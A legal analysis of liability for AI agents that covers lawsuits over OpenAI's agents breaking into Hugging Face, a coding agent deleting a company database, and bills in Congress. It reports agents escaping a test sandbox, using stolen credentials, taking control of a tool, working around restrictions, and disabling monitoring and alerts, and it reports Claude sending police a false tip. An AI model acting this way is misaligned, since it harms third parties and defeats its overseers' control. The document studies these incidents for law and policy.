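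Yao notes that California's law AB 316 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that it acted autonomously, so Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS could not escape liability there by calling the agent "rogue". Railway, which had no part in making or using the agent, could still argue that the others were more to blame.

Other scholars would avoid such detailed inquiries. Yao cites David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that strict liability might be the only stable way to deal with advanced AI systems. Strict liability would help the poisoned tenant more than PocketOS, since strict product liability does not usually cover purely financial losses.

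Insurance and compensation funds could pay victims without settling who was at fault. The insurer HSB introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, a month before the deletion. A policy like that might pay a rental firm's claim even if PocketOS could not, though Yao warns that insurance alone can make companies less careful. Lower premiums for agents that ask before deleting anything would reduce that problem and reward Cursor for building the confirmation step that PocketOS needed.

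## The OpenAI agent lawsuits: disclosure used as proof of knowledge

After the PocketOS deletion, each of the four companies could blame the other three. OpenAI could not do this when its experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents, and Hugging Face was a third party. Plaintiffs in two California lawsuits now use OpenAI's own warnings and reports to argue that it knew its agents were dangerous.

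### The attack

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model in a sandbox, which should have kept the agents away from other people's systems. The agents got out, and *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

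A more detailed timeline comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit that sued OpenAI on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST took much of it from two reports of 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by the research nonprofit METR. LASST alleges that:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through an internal software tool.
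- On 26 June, they took administrator control of that tool.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the tool offline, and on 7 July it resumed the tests.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents attacked Hugging Face. About 700 took part.

If this is right, the events of early July are worse for OpenAI than any general warning it published, because the company had found a problem with this particular test and then restarted it. But taking a tool offline does not show that OpenAI's staff understood what the agents had done with it, so a court would want to see their messages from those two days.

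### LASST's claims

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break another law. Here, that law is the state's computer crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing access to it, without permission.

Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" is probably LASST's biggest difficulty. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* says the suit accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of its agents were running amok. Even if LASST proves this, a judge may require proof that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking into another company,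 not just that they were misbehaving in a test.

LASST also blames OpenAI's test setup, alleging that the company switched off the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking, then gave the agents tasks that they could not solve in the intended way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had described a similar hazard about five months earlier, reporting that the model kept finding unapproved workarounds when its task was impossible. Although that finding was about a different company's model, a plaintiff in a negligence case could still use it to show what a careful developer should have expected.

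To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. In 2023 California's highest court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a doctors' association's lawsuit against the insurer Aetna. LASST will have to show that it spent the time responding to the attack, not preparing to sue over it.

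LASST is asking for its legal fees and an injunction, but not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It would let a judge punish the company for contempt if such access happened again, though OpenAI could object that it merely repeats the law. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

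Whitmer has called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff", but it has not sued. If it sued for its losses, OpenAI could argue comparative fault, since the agents allegedly used leaked Hugging Face credentials. That argument is of little use against LASST, whose case involves no damages to divide.

OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's claims

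California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading its customers and the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something everyone shares, such as public safety. In the California Department of Justice's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. He wants a judge to order the company to change the practices he objects to, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties.

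OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that most of the incidents the company had identified were of low severity, with little or no impact. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) also quotes his complaint that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. As of 17 November, there were no reports of a ruling or a court response from OpenAI.

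Pusateri's point about other labs is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all said their models staged similar attacks. But it is an awkward defence, because if every major developer had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. OpenAI would do better to show that its precautions were as good as its competitors', although a jury could still decide that the whole industry had been careless.

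### How the state uses OpenAI's own words

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. To show that OpenAI knew, he alleges that the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He adds that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off when it trains and experiments. A jury could infer that OpenAI knew roughly what its models might do without safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it has to test a model's hacking abilities without safeguards to find out how dangerous the model is.

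OpenAI's assurances may hurt it more than its warnings do. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. Bonta alleges that this was misleading and that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. The assurances help him show that OpenAI deceived people about how well it was controlling a danger it knew about, and the warnings are evidence of that knowledge. A typical system card contains both kinds of statement, often on the same page.

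Some of the material Bonta cites dates from after the attack. Boone reports that Bonta relies on OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and on its research a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI has also told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A report from October does not prove what OpenAI knew in July, unless it describes things the company had already seen by then. It is better evidence that the danger continues, which matters when a judge decides whether to order changes.

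Neither plaintiff seems to rely mainly on a system card. Bonta does not mention one in the opening paragraphs of his complaint, where he sets out his case on what OpenAI knew. LASST's account of the attack draws on OpenAI's technical report, METR's report and an OpenAI blog post. One likely reason is that developers publish system cards when they release a model, and these agents ran on models that OpenAI had not released. A card for an earlier model could still show what the company knew about how its models tended to behave.

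On 12 November four nonprofits filed a third suit, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. Such remarks are fairly weak evidence in a case about a particular accident, because someone can fear that a future AI will destroy civilisation without knowing that today's agent steals passwords. A system card that reports that behaviour is much better evidence.

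### Why OpenAI cannot simply blame the agents

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316 and in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents did the hacking on their own. LASST cites the section and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer.

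Under the section, a defendant may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI therefore cannot shift the blame to its agents, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what they would do. A company's earlier warnings most weaken the claim that the harm was unforeseeable, so they matter more now that the company cannot blame the AI.

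The two sides may also disagree about whether the section affects the word "knowingly". OpenAI could say that its staff did not know the agents were getting into Hugging Face. LASST might reply that this is the banned defence in different words. OpenAI seems to have the better argument, because it would only be denying something LASST has to prove, and the section does not excuse a plaintiff from proving its case. The section's wording is also a problem for LASST because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's.

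In the more usual case, where a landlord deploys another company's model, section 1714.46 would stop both the landlord and the developer from blaming the agent. They could still blame each other, and both would rely on the system card. The developer would use it to show that the landlord had been warned of the danger, and the landlord would use it to show that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

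Bonta has taken the same position in public. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes him rejecting the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" and saying that the people who "create and operate" the machines must accept responsibility. That phrase would cover a deployer as well as a developer.

### Anthropic's report and its warning to investors

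On 9 October 2026, ten days after LASST sued OpenAI, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

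In the first paragraph of their complaint, the nonprofits suing the five developers mention an incident in which Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. They also mention one in which Claude got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data.

The October report and the Claude Opus 4.6 system card would together support a plausible case that Anthropic knew in February how its models behaved when something blocked them. Anthropic could point out that the false tip came from a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. That would help if this behaviour were limited to Opus 4.6, but the October report suggests it was not.

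Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue them for hiding any. In a filing of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted this in their complaint. Anthropic could hardly have left the risk out, because its own shareholders might then have sued, but disclosing it gave future plaintiffs evidence.

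### The FTC chairman's view

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what someone told it to do.

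Ferguson's account of the records seems too simple. Brinsa points out that the agent in the PocketOS case broke its written rules, although it never exceeded the access people had given it. If LASST's account is right, the agents that attacked Hugging Face fit Ferguson's description even less well. OpenAI had told them to solve test problems but had also tried to confine them to a sandbox. METR found reasoning in which some of them described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". None of this makes the agents legally responsible, and Ferguson's conclusion could still be right even if his account of the records is wrong.

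His remarks have no legal force, and his record suggests he would not hold developers liable for everything their models do. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. He thought a company selling a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will break the law with it. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

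The Rytr test is hard to apply to agents, because an over-eager agent may break the law for a customer who never wanted it to. But if the FTC asked what a developer had reason to know about its own model, it would naturally start with the system card.

### Whether a system card proves that the developer knew

A party to a lawsuit generally cannot use the hearsay rule to keep its own published statements out of evidence, so a plaintiff can usually show a developer's system card to the jury. Lawyers disagree about how much the card proves.

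*Architectural Negligence*, a Stanford Law School commentary on *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, argues that OpenAI's disclosures damage its defence. In that case, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT, which had told a woman that her lawyer's advice was wrong. The commentary predicts that OpenAI will invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. It argues that OpenAI's system card weakens this defence, because a company that describes in detail how it shapes a model's answers cannot easily present itself as a neutral channel for them. It adds that OpenAI's published research on why models make up facts shows that the harm was foreseeable.

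The commentary compares the case with two that Meta lost in March 2026. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading consumers about safety, and a California jury awarded $6 million in a case against Meta and YouTube. The state of New Mexico had obtained internal documents and employee warnings that Meta had disregarded. AI developers, by contrast, publish some of this kind of information voluntarily. The newsletter scenarica makes the same comparison with tobacco cases, in which victims spent decades trying to prove that cigarette makers knew the risks.

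But both comparisons overlook how disclosure can help AI developers. Juries punished Meta partly for misleading people, and a company that publishes a danger is not concealing it. In the Florida case *Tesla v. Banner*, repeated warnings helped to protect Tesla from punitive damages even though they showed that it knew drivers misused Autopilot. A detailed card may therefore help to prove that a developer foresaw an accident but weaken the case for punishing the developer.

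The Stanford commentary also uses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that developers cannot explain or predict their models' individual outputs. It concludes that, if he is right, developers cannot claim that the failures were unpredictable. This goes too far, because a developer may know that its model will sometimes fail without having any reason to expect a particular failure. Courts usually require the general type of harm to be foreseeable, so a card that reports stolen passwords is much more useful to a plaintiff than an admission that a model's outputs cannot be explained or predicted.

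Knowledge is only part of a negligence claim. A card that describes tests, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model is also evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect lawyers for AI companies to argue that the companies spoke often about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. scenarica suggests that a developer able to show a low enough failure rate might have a complete defence. That is optimistic if the developer could easily have lowered the rate further, since in the worked example with deleted data, even one failure in 20,000 tasks could justify a confirmation step.

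Developers also rely on their warnings when it helps them. In July 2026 Scott Winters sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to keep resting while dangerous blood clots formed. OpenAI replied that, under its terms, users should not depend on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. scenarica thinks this concedes that there was a danger to warn about. The concession is smaller than that, because a company can argue that it did not have to warn but did so anyway. Still, OpenAI can't easily tell one jury that its warnings protect it and another that they are not evidence of what it knew.

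### Whether lawsuits will make system cards vaguer

VandeHei and Allen write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. They expect company lawyers to push for milder language. Ramakrishnan similarly feared that developers would stop investigating risks they did not understand. If they are right, using system cards as proof of knowledge would punish the developers who disclose the most, and deployers would have less information about the agents they use.

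The disclosure laws in California and New York would prevent only part of this, because they let a developer cut its pages on everyday dangers such as invented emails or stolen access tokens.

The duty to warn gives developers a better reason to keep those pages. If tests show that an agent deletes data and the developer tells nobody, it has no warning to rely on when a customer sues, and the customer's lawyers can still demand the test results. Stopping the tests wouldn't help either, at least in California, where the duty also covers dangers that tests would have revealed. Ferguson has also suggested that the FTC's powers over businesses that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers that stay silent.

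Still, the lawyers who want milder language have a point, because a customer can demand those records only after filing a lawsuit, and may never suspect that the model was at fault. LASST could describe the Hugging Face attack in such detail largely because OpenAI had published a report on it. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer's agents cause ten accidents a year, each costing $1 million. With a vague card, victims sue over two of the ten and win 80% of the time, so the developer expects to pay $1.6 million. With a frank card, they sue over six but win only 40% of the time, because the warning is a good defence. The developer then expects to pay $2.4 million, which is $800,000 more than with the vague card.

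That calculation assumes the frank card prevents no accidents. If it prevented half of them, the expected bill would fall to $1.2 million. The frank card is cheaper for the developer once it prevents more than a third of the accidents. A short warning on the screen might do that, but a few paragraphs in a 212-page document probably would not. So developers stand to lose the most from honest warnings that hardly anyone reads.

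So far there is little sign that the lawsuits have stopped AI companies from disclosing risks. OpenAI disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring after LASST had sued it, and it published its research on supervision about a month later. Anthropic also published its report on real websites after the suit. Vague language in system cards predates the Hugging Face attack. Khuu and colleagues found plenty of it in OpenAI's GPT-5 card from August 2025, almost a year earlier.

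This evidence is limited. The October disclosures came when regulators and journalists were already asking questions, so staying silent may not have been realistic. They were also incident and research reports, not system cards. A fair test would compare system cards for similar models from before and after September 2026, and two months of new cards would not be enough.

OpenAI's response to Bonta's subpoenas may be an early sign of the caution that VandeHei and Allen predict. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta alleges the company answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and responsive. If Bonta is right, the company published its own account of the attack but was much less willing to hand over the records that would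 let others check it.

A lawyer trying to protect a developer would also do well to start with the developer's reassurances rather than its warnings. Bonta's deception claim depends on what OpenAI said about its monitoring and its sandboxes. A more modest description of the sandbox might have weakened that claim, but deleting a warning about hacking would not have.

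## Bills in Congress: immunity for disclosure, or liability despite it

A developer that frankly describes its agents' faults helps the people who sue it, and current law guarantees it little in return. The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would give developers immunity for certain accidents in exchange for publishing a model card. Other proposals would keep developers liable, or make them easier to sue, however much they disclosed.

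### What the RISE Act offers developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in June 2025. It would write a version of the learned intermediary rule into federal law and extend it from doctors to other professionals. A developer would be immune from civil liability for errors an AI product made while a "learned professional" was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to:

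- publish a model card before deployment, covering the product's training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, such as its hidden system prompt and its guidance to the people who rate answers during training
- give professionals "clear and conspicuous" documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses

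The documentation comes closest to what courts would call an adequate warning. A paragraph on page 103 of a system card would probably not be conspicuous enough. The standard for the model card is weaker, because the card only has to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers". If every developer's card became vaguer, the standard would weaken too.

In return, the developer would get more protection than a drug maker does. A drug maker that has warned the doctor can still face a claim that it designed the drug badly. The RISE Act makes no exception for design claims, so a developer that had documented a dangerous flaw would not have to defend its decision to leave the flaw in. The immunity also covers claims by people other than the client, so if an error in work for a client injured a passer-by, the passer-by could not sue the developer either.

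The bill's definition of an "error" includes actions as well as answers, so it covers agents. But the action must be "false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive, or incomplete" in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. The only other kind of error is failing to do something the product appears to offer. An invented email about a boiler inspection easily meets the first test. A deleted database meets neither very well, because a deletion is not false or misleading, and an agent that wipes some data while completing its task has not failed to do it. A developer could argue that every agent implicitly offers to work without destroying things. If a court disagreed, the immunity would not cover much of the behaviour described in system cards as over-eager.

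Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its medical agent sometimes copies allergies from the wrong patient's record. If the agent harms a patient on 20 March, the developer probably keeps its immunity, even if it has told no doctor, unless its silence was reckless. The patient could argue that the developer failed to document a known failure mode, as the bill requires, but that reading would leave the 30 days with little purpose. After the deadline, the developer loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the harm. This rule is more lenient than the law applied to Sterling Drug, which lost to Maxine Cornish because it was slow to warn doctors.

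The immunity would override state law, which is the basis of most tort claims. It would not protect developers from claims of fraud, knowing misrepresentation, recklessness or wilful misconduct.

### A doctor, an engineer and a programmer

The bill defines a learned professional as someone who has specialised training or skill, holds a licence or other authorisation from a federal or state authority, owes clients a duty of care under professional standards, and exercises "independent professional judgment" when using tools.

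A doctor who asks an AI product to suggest a dose, checks the suggestion and prescribes it meets all four. The drug analogy works best in this case because the doctor knows the patient and can reject the advice.

A licensed engineer also qualifies when using an agent to calculate how much ventilation a landlord's garage needs. If the agent gets the answer wrong and the engineer signs the plans, a tenant poisoned by exhaust fumes could sue the engineer but not the developer. The developer would have no immunity if the engineer were unlicensed.

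The result may be different if the engineer leaves the agent to run the fans overnight. The engineer is still licensed, but probably no one is exercising independent judgement while the agent works. A developer that sells an agent as needing no supervision would struggle to argue that a professional was supervising it. The bill is therefore much better suited to software whose output a professional reviews than to agents that act on their own.

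A software developer who runs a coding agent for a client does not meet the test, because US states do not require programmers to hold a licence. A certificate from a software company would not count, since a government authority must grant the authorisation. The RISE Act would therefore not have given Anthropic or Cursor immunity in the PocketOS case, and it would not apply to the landlord who uses an agent to cut his energy bill.

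For these users, ordinary state law would still determine how much a warning mattered, and state rules vary widely. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts four states and the District of Columbia where a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Another 12 states reduce the damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault. In 33 states, the plaintiff loses the whole claim once its share of fault reaches or exceeds half, depending on the state. If a jury assigned a deployer a few more percentage points of fault because of a system card, the deployer could therefore lose nothing extra, a small part of its damages or all of them.

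### What the injured client could still recover

Senator Cynthia Lummis wants clients to hold their own professionals responsible. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), she argues that doctors, lawyers and engineers must check an AI product's output and "stand behind the advice they deliver". Many professionals carry insurance, so a client with a good claim would often be compensated.

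But the developer's immunity under the bill applies even if the professional did nothing wrong. Suppose an AI product gives a dangerous dose that no reasonable doctor would have noticed, and the patient loses $1 million. The doctor was careful and so owes nothing, and the developer is immune. The patient bears the whole loss, even if the developer could have fixed the fault cheaply.

Suppose instead that the doctor was careless, and that a jury would have put 30% of the fault on the doctor and 70% on the developer. In a state where each defendant can be liable for the full amount, the patient may collect $1 million from the doctor, who cannot then recover the developer's $700,000 share because the developer is immune. In a state where defendants pay only their own shares, the patient may get only $300,000. The bill leaves this choice to state law, so whether the doctor or the patient bears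 the developer's share can depend on the state, even when the model card is the same.

### Whether releasing a model with a known danger is reckless

The exception for recklessness could weaken the bill's offer of immunity in exchange for disclosure. The bill does not define recklessness, but courts may follow the American Law Institute's definition. Under it, people act recklessly if they know of a danger and fail to take a precaution that involves so little burden compared with the risk that the failure shows indifference. A model card that describes the danger proves that the developer knew of it. To qualify for immunity, the developer would therefore have to publish proof of the first of these two elements of recklessness.

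Disclosure alone cannot prove recklessness, because every developer that met the bill's conditions for protection would then lose it. Whether a developer was reckless would depend on the precaution it left out. If a product for summarising medical records misses a detail 2% of the time, and doctors can easily check the summary against the record, releasing it with a warning seems reasonable. In the deletion example, by contrast, a confirmation step costs 50 cents a task and saves $7.60 even after a warning, so a developer that knew those figures and still left the step out might well look indifferent.

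Courts would sometimes disagree about this, as they did in the two Florida decisions on punitive damages against Tesla. A developer might therefore have to hand over its test results and go to trial before learning whether it was immune.

### The case for safe harbours and the objections

The RISE Act would create a safe harbour, which protects those who meet stated conditions from liability. Lummis argues that developers face legal risk even when licensed professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between state laws discourage investment. Her denial that the bill would create "blanket immunity" is fair, since it covers only certain users and errors.

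A better argument for the bill than the one about investment is that immunity would give developers a reason to resist if lawyers push them towards vaguer system cards, as VandeHei and Allen expect. A doctor would then know more about a product's faults, and so would everyone else who used the same model, because the card has to be public.

Haykel objects that safe harbours of this kind are voluntary, so careless or underfunded developers can stay out. That objection is only partly convincing, because developers that stay out can still be sued under ordinary law, though a company with nothing to lose will not fear a lawsuit. Haykel's worry about the science is stronger. OpenAI cleared its agent Operator for a limited release after building safeguards against unapproved purchases, but Operator still spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. If a leading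 developer cannot tell whether its safeguards work, a document describing them is a weak reason to excuse it from liability. Haykel also doubts that the industry's standards are mature enough to judge the quality of a disclosure.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that Haykel also examines, would require more than disclosure. Private organisations chartered by the state's attorney general would audit developers, and a developer that passed would get a defence against claims for injury or property damage. An audit would be better evidence of safety than a developer's own card. But the auditors would depend on developers for business and might compete for it by being lenient, and an audit could be out of date within weeks. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some proposals in other states would protect companies that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks,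 while others would make developers and deployers jointly liable.

### The AI LEAD Act: a warning answers one claim out of four

Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) took nearly the opposite approach in September 2025. Their *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would classify every AI system as a product, ending the argument about whether software is a product or a service, and would let injured people sue in federal court. "Harm" would include financial injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer block claims for purely financial losses.

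A plaintiff could win against a developer in any of four ways, by proving:

- careless design
- careless failure to give adequate warnings or instructions
- a broken promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been

A good system card helps a developer defend against the failure-to-warn claim. Under the bill, a warning is adequate if it gives an ordinary user enough information about foreseeable risks and safe use, and no warning is required for dangers obvious to such a user. For a coding agent, the ordinary user is presumably a programmer, who needs less explanation than someone who doesn't program.

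The card is much less useful against the other claims. The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a model's tendency to ignore limits would be part of its design even though nobody intended it. Plaintiffs suing over careless design would normally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. The bill applies that requirement only to the carelessness claim, so plaintiffs would probably try to avoid it by suing over an unreasonably dangerous defect. They could also argue that the developer could have foreseen misuse, which a card describing how customers misuse agents would help them prove.

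A card could even create liability, because the bill treats any material, positive statement about a product as a promise. Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 was more cautious than its predecessor about wiping storage volumes might count as such a promise. PocketOS would still have to show that the model was not more cautious, and one bad deletion is not enough to show that.

The bill would protect deployers more than developers. A deployer would be liable under it only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it, contrary to its intended use. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the federal lawsuit if the developer was also a defendant and could pay. A landlord who carelessly connected an agent to the ventilation might therefore be dismissed, although the tenant could probably still sue him for negligence under state law.

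Under these rules, the statement of what the product is for would protect a developer more than anything else in its system card. If the developer wrote that nobody should use its agent to control safety equipment, a landlord who read this and did so anyway would be intentionally misusing the product. A description of the agent's over-eagerness would not have the same effect. Developers would therefore have a reason to list their intended uses very narrowly, but they would still be liable for misuse they could foresee, so the tenant might recover from both the landlord and the developer.

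If the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's reach, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed, so the victim is less likely to go unpaid. A business that builds on a free model from a foreign developer would be taking a serious risk, however careful it was.

The bill would also make terms in a contract between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if they waive anyone's rights or "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability. Cursor's liability cap might fail this test, though a court could find a cap between two businesses reasonable. LawAI, a think tank that advises on AI legislation, similarly recommends considering limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities to avoid responsibility.

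A drafting problem might keep PocketOS from benefiting from the bill. The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but the clause that allows lawsuits mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. Unless Congress corrected this, a company that lost its database might need a state attorney general to sue.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the accident happened earlier. The National Law Review notes that this raises questions of fairness and due process. A developer that set its prices and wrote its contracts under the old rules could fairly object to being judged under new ones.

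### The administration's preference for liability, and the gaps in it

The Trump administration wants to keep AI safe through liability and has resisted new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for "the creators" to be "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, agrees that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the consequences of not doing so.

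Bessent's principle is hard to reconcile with the RISE Act, which would excuse the creators of AI products from some of the liability he relies on. His principle also leaves open how much a deployer should pay. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

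Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, raised the more basic objection that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law requires intent, but an agent has no legal responsibility of its own, and the people behind it may not have intended anything illegal. A victim can still sue for negligence, but that claim fails if everyone took reasonable care.

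The gap in liability that Weil warns of arises when an agent causes harm despite sensible precautions. The attack on Hugging Face may fall outside it. If the allegations are true, OpenAI restarted a test after its agents had already got out, and a jury could well call that careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability when reasonable care cannot remove the danger to third parties. Tort law already denies damages for many other accidents that happen despite reasonable care, but most of those did not involve a product whose makers predict its misbehaviour in writing.

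Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for dangers. In addition to liability, Ramakrishnan would have the government or neutral experts regulate developers before any accident happens.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act: hacking without human intent

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill in late September 2026 that would fill part of the gap. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to cover companies whose agents break into other people's systems. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives separate tests for the two sides:

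- An operator, meaning the business that runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or losses.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not build in reasonable safeguards.

Both would face civil and criminal liability, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison.

Under these tests, a system card could make both the developer and the operator more likely to be liable. Developers commonly publish the results of hacking tests, which show that they knew what their models could do. A warning alone would probably not count as a reasonable safeguard, because it does not stop an agent from breaking into anything. An operator that had read the warning would find it harder to deny knowing about the danger.

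A drawback of holding developers to what they "should have known" but operators only to what they "knew" is that an operator might avoid liability by never opening the system card, whereas a developer could not avoid it by refusing to test its model. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. That would cover a company that had told its staff not to read the card, but not the many businesses that never thought of reading it.

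The hacking bill would not help the poisoned tenant, because that case involved no hacking. The bill's political prospects are also uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China at a hearing on 30 September. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified there that state tort law is flexible enough to handle many of these cases, but that criminal laws written for humans may fail where they require proof of intent. He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

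### The CLAIM Act: liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill along those lines a week later. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Warning customers is one way of taking care, so on that description a warning would not protect the developer from the tenant's claim.

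The case for such a rule is strongest when the victim is a third party. The tenant could not have read the card, refused the agent or negotiated a better contract, and she would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, makes a similar argument for its model bill, which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It complains that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can barely test or fix the underlying model.

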